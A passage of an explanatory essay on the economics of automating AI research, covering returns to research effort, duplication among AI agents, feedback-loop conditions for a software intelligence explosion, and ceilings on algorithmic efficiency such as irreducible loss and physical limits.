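Teamwork is the other way to widen access. Two researchers who each know ten different ideas can form 2,048 combinations separately and more than a million together. If ω is zero, they make as many discoveries together as they would apart, but if ω is 0.1, they make 30 together compared with 20 apart. This advantage disappears if the researchers know the same things, as copies of one AI model do unless they have worked on different problems.

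The same three economists later modelled research as a prioritised search in several stages, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026). In their model, AI ranks candidates before anyone pays for expensive tests, and better predictions can make research cheaper and shorter.

Better ranking could also make fishing out look worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates work. Researchers who test them in random order find about one success per 100 tests throughout. If AI places all ten among the first 100, researchers find one per ten tests in that group and none afterward. They save a great deal of money, but an economist who estimated β from these results would get a higher value than before, unless the ten discoveries had made new candidates available.

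### When AI systems have the same ideas

Duplication could lower λ as the number of researchers increases. Suppose every agent picks one of 1,000 untested ideas at random. A hundred agents will try about 95 different ideas and a thousand will try about 632, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8 over that range. If all the agents prefer the same 100 ideas, a hundred agents will try about 63 and a thousand will try about 100, so λ is only about 0.2. With the same β, *r* would be about a quarter as high as in the first case.

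A shared record of attempts would prevent much of this repetition, and AI agents can probably keep and read such records more thoroughly than people do. But it would not widen the range of ideas they prefer. Nearly all the models in Prime Intellect's August tests found similar ideas, even though the models came from several companies.

AI may also draw researchers towards areas with plenty of data, where it works best. Economists call this the streetlight effect. Hao and colleagues, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, studied papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. AI users may have been more productive to begin with, so the study doesn't show that AI tripled their output.

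AI can also lead researchers into neglected areas. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, increased basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown, relative to those with known structures. AlphaFold2 supplied the missing data for these proteins, which may explain why it had the opposite effect from tools that rely on plentiful existing data. In machine learning, a low-compute test for unusual network designs might have a similar effect.

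### Near and distant combinations

Commercial incentives could also influence which ideas researchers combine. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms choose how different the ideas they combine should be. Combinations of more distant ideas succeed less often but add more to knowledge when they succeed. AI makes every combination easier, but it helps distant ones most. In their main simulation, automating 80% of research tasks makes successes about 1.9 times as frequent at a distance of 1 and 3.4 times as frequent at a distance of 2.

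A firm that innovates successfully has a monopoly until someone else makes the next innovation. Distant combinations open more opportunities for further research, which attracts rivals and shortens the monopoly. AI also makes those rivals faster. At some point, the risk of losing the monopoly early can outweigh the benefit of finding distant combinations more easily, and firms turn back to smaller improvements.

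In the main simulation, this happens when AI does about 80% of research tasks. In another, where distant successes are more valuable and open more opportunities, it happens at about 25%. Knowledge growth in the second simulation rises until AI does about 70% of the tasks, because more frequent discoveries make up for their smaller size, and then it falls. If distant combinations opened no more opportunities than near ones, further automation would never push firms back towards near ones.

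The high uncovering ratio *k* that makes distant combinations most useful to the field therefore also discourages firms from pursuing them. Bazzichi and colleagues find that firms choose combinations that are closer together than is best for society, at least when a typical innovation raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 172%.

These results come from chosen equations and parameter values, not from data on firms. In two models by the economist Joshua Gans, the timing is nearly the opposite, with moderately capable AI encouraging incremental research and only highly capable AI encouraging novelty. Gans varies how capable the AI is, whereas Bazzichi and colleagues vary the share of tasks it performs, so both patterns could occur. Neither set of results gives much reason to assume that better AI will steadily raise *r*.

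### Estimates for software

The historical value of *r* is uncertain even before AI changes it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives estimates for several kinds of software and for the US economy.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Number of tests of proposed changes | 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 |
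| Computer vision | Number of authors | Median above 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Number of authors | Median above 1 |
| Programs for logic problems | Number of authors | Median above 1 |
| Linear programming | Number of authors | Median above 1 |
| US economy | Total research effort | About 0.25 to 0.32 |

The Stockfish estimate has the best data, because developers record how much each change improves the program. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Each estimate for the other four kinds of software depends on a single average growth rate, and none is significantly above 1. Software still appears to have much higher returns than the economy as a whole. But the Stockfish figure measures the returns to running more tests, and AI labour alone would not provide those tests.

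In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put *r* above 1. They cite an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubles every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of fixed quality halved about every 3.6 months, although this partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They use 6 months as a reasonable doubling time for both training and running efficiency.

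To get *r*, we divide the doubling time of effort by the doubling time of *A*. If effort triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months. A 6-month doubling time for *A* then gives an *r* of about 1.3, and the range of 5 to 14 months gives an *r* of 1.5 to 0.5. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field, so their conclusion also depends on which researchers they counted.

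A larger correction is needed if AI increases only labour and the supply of experiment compute stays fixed. If labour and compute combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and labour has a weight of one third, doubling labour raises research effort by only 26%. The weight is based on an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. They show that an input's share of spending equals its weight if a laboratory minimises its costs.

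We have to divide each estimate of *r* by three before comparing it with the threshold for acceleration. Stockfish's 0.83 becomes 0.28, and the 1.3 for language models becomes about 0.4. A field would need an original *r* above 3 to accelerate through AI labour alone. But if better algorithms also mean that useful experiments need fewer resources, the supply of experiments grows with *A* and much of this correction disappears.

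### Whether the current feedback loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues include the effect of AI capability directly in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

direct spillover + loop through capabilities > 1

The direct spillover is the percentage by which the flow of improvements changes when *A* rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. In the Jones equation it is 1 − β. The loop is the additional effect when higher efficiency produces more capable AI, which then contributes more to research.

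If AI affects progress only through research effort, we can rearrange the condition as a product:

r × (effort gained per point of capability) × (points gained as A rises) > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Their calibration uses the following values:

- They take *r* to be 1, because *A* and research effort both roughly tripled each year.
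- Their value for the last factor is 6.5, which means that each doubling of *A* adds about 4.5 points.
- Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires each point to raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

For comparison, they estimate the actual gain from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. They assume AI gave engineers no benefit at the start of this period, and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, well below 1.

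If we instead use the gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey, the product is only about 0.1 to 0.3. These surveys also cover people's productivity, but research needs compute too. If labour has a weight of one third, even the fourfold gain gives a product of about 0.2.

Changing the estimate for the growth of *A* has a large effect in the other direction. The table keeps the other values the same.

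| Annual growth of A | r | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, for small training runs | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold, for frontier training runs | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold, the value in the calibration | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold, including methods after pretraining | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10-fold, a higher estimate of the same kind | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The last row would satisfy the condition, but it fits badly with the value of 6.5. At that value, a 16-point gain corresponds to about a 12-fold rise in *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute. If *A* had grown tenfold a year, that growth alone would have produced nearly all of the gain in the first year, so larger training runs and later progress could have added almost nothing.

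The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. Suppose the first ten points raised productivity 1.4-fold and the last six raised it from 1.4-fold to 4-fold. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last six would have added about 19%, which is enough for acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. They think the gain per point is increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

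They also suggest a way to estimate the gain without surveys. Older estimates imply that one point of capability has the same effect as adding 15–30% more AI researchers. For a laboratory that minimises its costs, the effect on total research effort is this figure times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. Even the 9% figure implies a share of 30–60%, but coding agents used at most 1% of OpenAI's research compute in early 2026. Either the reported gains are too high or laboratories were spending far too little on AI labour.

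Recombination would raise the direct spillover, because a discovery that others can reuse makes later research more productive. In the calibration, *r* is 1. If λ is also 1, the direct spillover is zero and the loop contributes about 0.6. A spillover above about 0.4, which corresponds to a β below 0.6 and an *r* above 1.7, would be enough for acceleration even if AI's contribution did not improve further.

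Capable AI might also increase the spillover by finding new uses for old results. In the calibrated model, capability affects research only through effort. Adding this second effect would risk double counting, since engineers who reported a fourfold gain may already have included the benefit of finding and reusing old results.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

The laboratory finding most relevant to *r* in Cunningham and colleagues' collection comes from Anthropic, where Favaro and Clark compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Better decisions could raise the success rate of experiments, but the result doesn't show whether this advantage grows as *A* rises.

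Reports on autonomous research are mixed. In recent tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging. OpenAI's growing use of coding agents is also consistent with a constant *r*, since the agents are an input to research that had become more useful.

None of these findings is an estimate of *r*, and most concern only parts of the research process. Forecasts of overall acceleration don't estimate *r* either. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that effective compute, *A* × *T*, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. That acceleration could come from more effort, higher returns or larger training runs.

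### How to measure a change in r

Laboratories could publish the growth rates of *A* and of research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, but the ratio of the first to the second equals *r* only on a steady path. Suppose *r* is 1 and effort suddenly starts to grow twice as fast. At first *A* grows at the same rate as before, so the ratio falls to 0.5 and the returns appear to have halved. A sharp increase in AI labour could produce this error when people most wanted to know whether *r* had changed.

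An experiment could avoid the problem by testing an older and a newer AI system on several versions of the same training program, from less to more efficient. Each system would get the same budget for every version. The table shows how much each might improve the program if the older system faces a β of 1.

| Starting level of A | Older AI | Newer AI that adds effort | Newer AI that lowers β to 0.5 |
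|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 4% |

A test at only the highest level could not distinguish the two newer systems, because both improve the program by 4% there. Across all three levels, the system that adds effort always produces twice the improvement of the older one, while the advantage of the system that lowers β grows with *A*. Researchers could estimate λ separately by running 1, 10 and 100 agents at the same time from the same starting point. If ten times as many agents produced five times as much improvement, λ would be about 0.7.

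The experiment would need programs whose later improvements were not public, because an AI system may have memorized published ones, as Opus 4.7 had in METR's speedrun test. Laboratories could use old versions of their own unpublished training code. They would also need a program with plenty of room for improvement, because every system's gains would shrink near a hard limit and β would seem high for all of them.

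## Limits on algorithmic efficiency

Fishing out and a hard limit, or ceiling, can look alike in the data. Under fishing out, researchers can in principle still reach any level of *A* with enough effort, whereas a ceiling bounds the total gain regardless of effort.

Suppose λ is 1, *r* is 0.5 and *X* is all the research effort so far. With suitable units, the Jones equation gives A = √X. One simple way to add a ceiling *M* is

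1/A = 1/√X + 1/M

The table uses a ceiling of 1,000. The last column shows the *r* that researchers would measure at each point under the ceiling.

| Total effort | A with fishing out only | A with a ceiling | Measured r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 91 | 0.45 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 500 | 0.25 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 909 | 0.05 |

At a total effort of 10,000, the curves are only 9% apart and the measured *r* has fallen by 0.05. The estimate of *r* for the chess program Stockfish had a standard error three times the size of that fall, so nobody could detect the change in real data. But once total effort reaches a million, no amount of further research can double *A*.

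### Hardware use

Some limits on efficiency gains are easy to calculate. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel running at 50% of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. This follows from the definition of peak speed, so calculating the limit only requires measuring the kernel's current speed.

However, the limit applies only to one calculation on one chip. FlexAttention skips most of the attention table when it uses a sliding window, which saves far more time than any kernel could save by calculating the whole table faster.

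### The irreducible loss

Language models have a different kind of limit, because text is partly unpredictable. Consider a model that predicts tosses of a fair coin. If it gives heads and tails 50% each, its average loss is 1 bit per toss. If it gives heads 70%, its loss is about 1.13 bits, and no prediction gets the average below 1. For any data,

loss = entropy of the data + penalty for wrong probabilities

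and the penalty is never negative. The entropy is therefore a floor, called the irreducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that it equals the loss of the best possible predictor, so larger models and more data can't lower it.

The theorem doesn't give the height of the floor for real text. Researchers estimate it by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve such as

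L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the floor. Far above the floor, loss falls along an almost straight line on a logarithmic plot. As *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) points out, the line flattens as the loss approaches *E*.

*E* is difficult to estimate by extrapolation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted curves with and without a floor to six models from the Pythia series, and the two exponents for model size differed by nearly a factor of two. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) shows that the choice of formula matters even more. With the formula above, its estimate of *E* for program code is 0.2193, which would be almost nine tenths of the predicted loss for a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. With another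 formula, Farseer, the estimate is close to zero.

The floor also depends on how much text the model can use as context. A long passage of code often has only one continuation in the data, so a model with a longer context has less uncertainty about what comes next.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from published models to estimate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for ordinary text with 512 bytes of context. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. No model can beat the true floor, so the floor is at most 0.638 if Kimi's training data did not include the test text. The extrapolated figure of 0.593 is much less certain.

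Even when loss is only 7% above the floor, narrowing the remaining gap could take a lot of progress. If the gap shrinks with the 0.15th power of compute (an illustrative value), halving it takes about 100 times as much compute or a 100-fold rise in *A*. The floor limits what a higher *A* can achieve, but it doesn't limit *A* directly, because *A* measures the compute needed to reach a loss that is possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that if capability had a hard ceiling, *A* could therefore accelerate while capability did not.

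### Information in the training data

A fixed data set raises the lowest loss a model can reach. Under the formula for code, an infinitely large model trained on a trillion tokens would still have a loss of 0.239, compared with 0.247 for the model with 10 billion parameters. Nearly all further improvement would have to come from more data or from learning more from each token.

This is an extrapolation from one way of training, and researchers disagree about how far it applies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ho and others argue that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data. If so, better algorithms could raise the limit set by a fixed amount of data. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is actually improvement in the data, which would make the supply of good data much more important.

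Information theory sets a strict limit on algorithms. No algorithm can pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities with less than 10 bits of information. But nobody knows how many bits a skill such as AI research requires. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so a chess program is limited by computing power rather than information. AI researchers can also get new information by running experiments, if they have the compute.

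### When one part holds back the rest

Suppose a training run consists of two steps that take 50 hours each. If researchers make the first step 10 times faster, the run takes 55 hours, and if they make it 100 times faster, it takes 50.5. Even if the first step took no time at all, the run would take 50 hours, so perfecting one step only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

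1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

This has the same form as the curve at the start of the section. A step that nobody improves limits the whole process, even if the other step can improve without limit.

They use the formula to explain why AI-assisted research might produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose a run has two steps, one taking 99 hours and the other one hour, and AI can improve only the longer step. The first halving of that step's duration takes 10 weeks, and each later halving takes 20% less time than the one before. Overall efficiency grows by about 7% a week at first and by about 16% a week during the sixth halving. By the tenth, growth has fallen below 7% a week because the one-hour step now makes up most of the run, even though the AI is improving the other step faster than ever.

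During the first six halvings, this would look exactly like self-sustaining acceleration. The spurt ends unless AI also learns to improve the other step. It would also end if the step that AI improves had a low ceiling, as the half-efficient kernel does. Both limits are plausible in machine learning, since AI seems to help most with changes that are quick to check.

### The distance to human learning and beyond

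None of these limits shows how much AI software as a whole can still improve. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, compared AI training with human learning to try to estimate how much room for improvement will remain when AI can fully automate AI research.

Davidson and Houlden assume that training such a system takes 10^28 operations. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, so 30 years of human learning takes about 10^24 operations. If each operation is equally useful to the AI and the brain when they do research, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient, or four orders of magnitude. Because both figures are uncertain, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

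Human learning is not the limit either, so they list ways to improve on it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100-fold |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10-fold |
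| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30-fold |
| Better coordination than through language | 3 to 10-fold |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They equate this with 6 to 16 years of AI progress, because the effective compute used in training has recently grown about tenfold a year.

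In the model, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. Because *r* already accounts for fixed experiment compute, progress accelerates while *r* is above 1. The table shows how many orders of magnitude of progress that allows.

| Starting r | Ceiling 6 orders away | Ceiling 11 orders away | Ceiling 16 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (their median) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
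| 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

With Davidson and Houlden's median values, acceleration ends after less than a fifth of the distance to the ceiling. This is much more pessimistic than the curve at the start of the section, where *r* had hardly changed halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. They say that returns could fall even sooner than in their model, or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

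By one estimate, full automation has a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. The ceiling on algorithmic efficiency has little effect on the first figure, since in the simulations it is always at least six years of progress away. It has a large effect on the second, because in 40% of the simulations it is less than ten years of progress away, which makes ten years of progress impossible at any speed.

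The guess about the ceiling also affects the starting value of *r*. An earlier estimate of 1.7 was reduced to 1.2 to allow for progress before full automation, assuming the ceiling was 10 orders of magnitude away. If it were five orders of magnitude away, the same method would give about 0.7, and progress would never accelerate. If it were 20 away, *r* would be about 1.4.

### A brain and a training run

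The comparison with the brain is the weakest part of this estimate. A brain and a language model learn different things. One model can absorb far more text than any person could read, and developers can copy it as often as they like. Treating each operation as equally useful in both is a convenient way to get a number, and Davidson and Houlden describe the estimate as a toy calculation.

A newborn brain also starts with the results of evolution, while a model usually starts with random weights. The human genome holds fewer than about a billion bits, so it can't contain much detailed knowledge. But a very good learning algorithm might be short and still take an enormous search to find. In that case, the brain would be evidence that efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers could discover it soon.

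The largest gain in the list depends on applying Chinchilla scaling, the rule for language models, to the brain. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections and receives about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it receives one per second. That would be far too little data for a language model of the same size. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule.

Their range can't refer to *A* in its usual sense, either. If *A* rose by 16 orders of magnitude, training the same system would take only 10^12 operations, which a brain performs in a millisecond by their figures. They say they mean improvements in capability at fixed compute, and that the possible reduction in compute at fixed capability could be much smaller. The upper part of the range therefore also assumes that more effective compute will keep improving AI as it has in the past.

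A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* asked why better learning algorithms should bring a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a 3-million-fold one. Davidson agreed that this figure was especially poorly grounded, though he had interviewed people about possible gains and asked others to review the results. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model's range, which would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. But he defended the estimate as informative because ten orders of magnitude is far more than machine learning has achieved so far.

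The historical comparison supports him on that point. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold, or less than three orders of magnitude, between 2019 and 2026. Even the low end of the range would be twice that. This is a reason to be cautious about the high end, but past progress can't show where the limit is.

### Can new methods get around a ceiling?

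Recombination suggests a good reply to arguments about ceilings. A ceiling on one task's efficiency doesn't limit the number of tasks, architectures or objectives, and a new method can replace a quantity near its limit with a different one. When several search methods got stuck at similar bounds on one of AlphaEvolve's inequalities, Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem, and all the methods improved. Reasoning models are a larger example. Developers train them to produce correct answers as well as to predict text, so the floor on text-prediction error doesn't directly limit their scores.

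*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* distinguishes uncertainty that more context can remove from uncertainty that remains in any context. For example, a model can't reliably predict whether a firm writes the day or the month first until its context includes the firm's convention. But if two editors would choose different headlines for the same article, more context may not make the choice predictable. Changing the task is sometimes the only option in such cases, and the paper recommends using AI for only the predictable part.

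A succession of new methods could therefore take efficiency far past the limit of any one of them. Davidson and Houlden don't model such radical changes, and they say this makes them underestimate the chance of extreme progress. They say they also underestimate the chance that current methods stop working soon.

The reply is weaker when hardware is fixed. New tasks help the feedback loop only if they make AI better at AI research, and every new method still has to run on the same chips. At 10^21 operations a second, the rate Davidson and Houlden assume, a laboratory has about 3 × 10^28 operations a year for everything it does. Limits on information also apply to all methods, including new ones. Suppose a skill requires a billion bits of information and training takes at least one operation per bit. No sequence of new architectures could then reduce training below 10^9 operations. That is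 about 19 orders of magnitude below the laboratory's yearly total, so the limit might not matter for a long time.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) calculate how much more efficient chips could become before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. One joule can erase at most 3 × 10^20 bits. If an operation erases about ten bits, a perfect chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, which is about 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today's figure of about 10^13. Reversible computing could in principle go further, because it avoids erasing bits.

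Changing an ordinary chip's software cannot make it reversible. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software has room to improve by roughly 13 orders of magnitude, or about 19 if chips improve too. Building more chips could raise the total to 24 with energy captured on Earth. The hardware gains require new factories and power plants, so they are not available to a software-only intelligence explosion.
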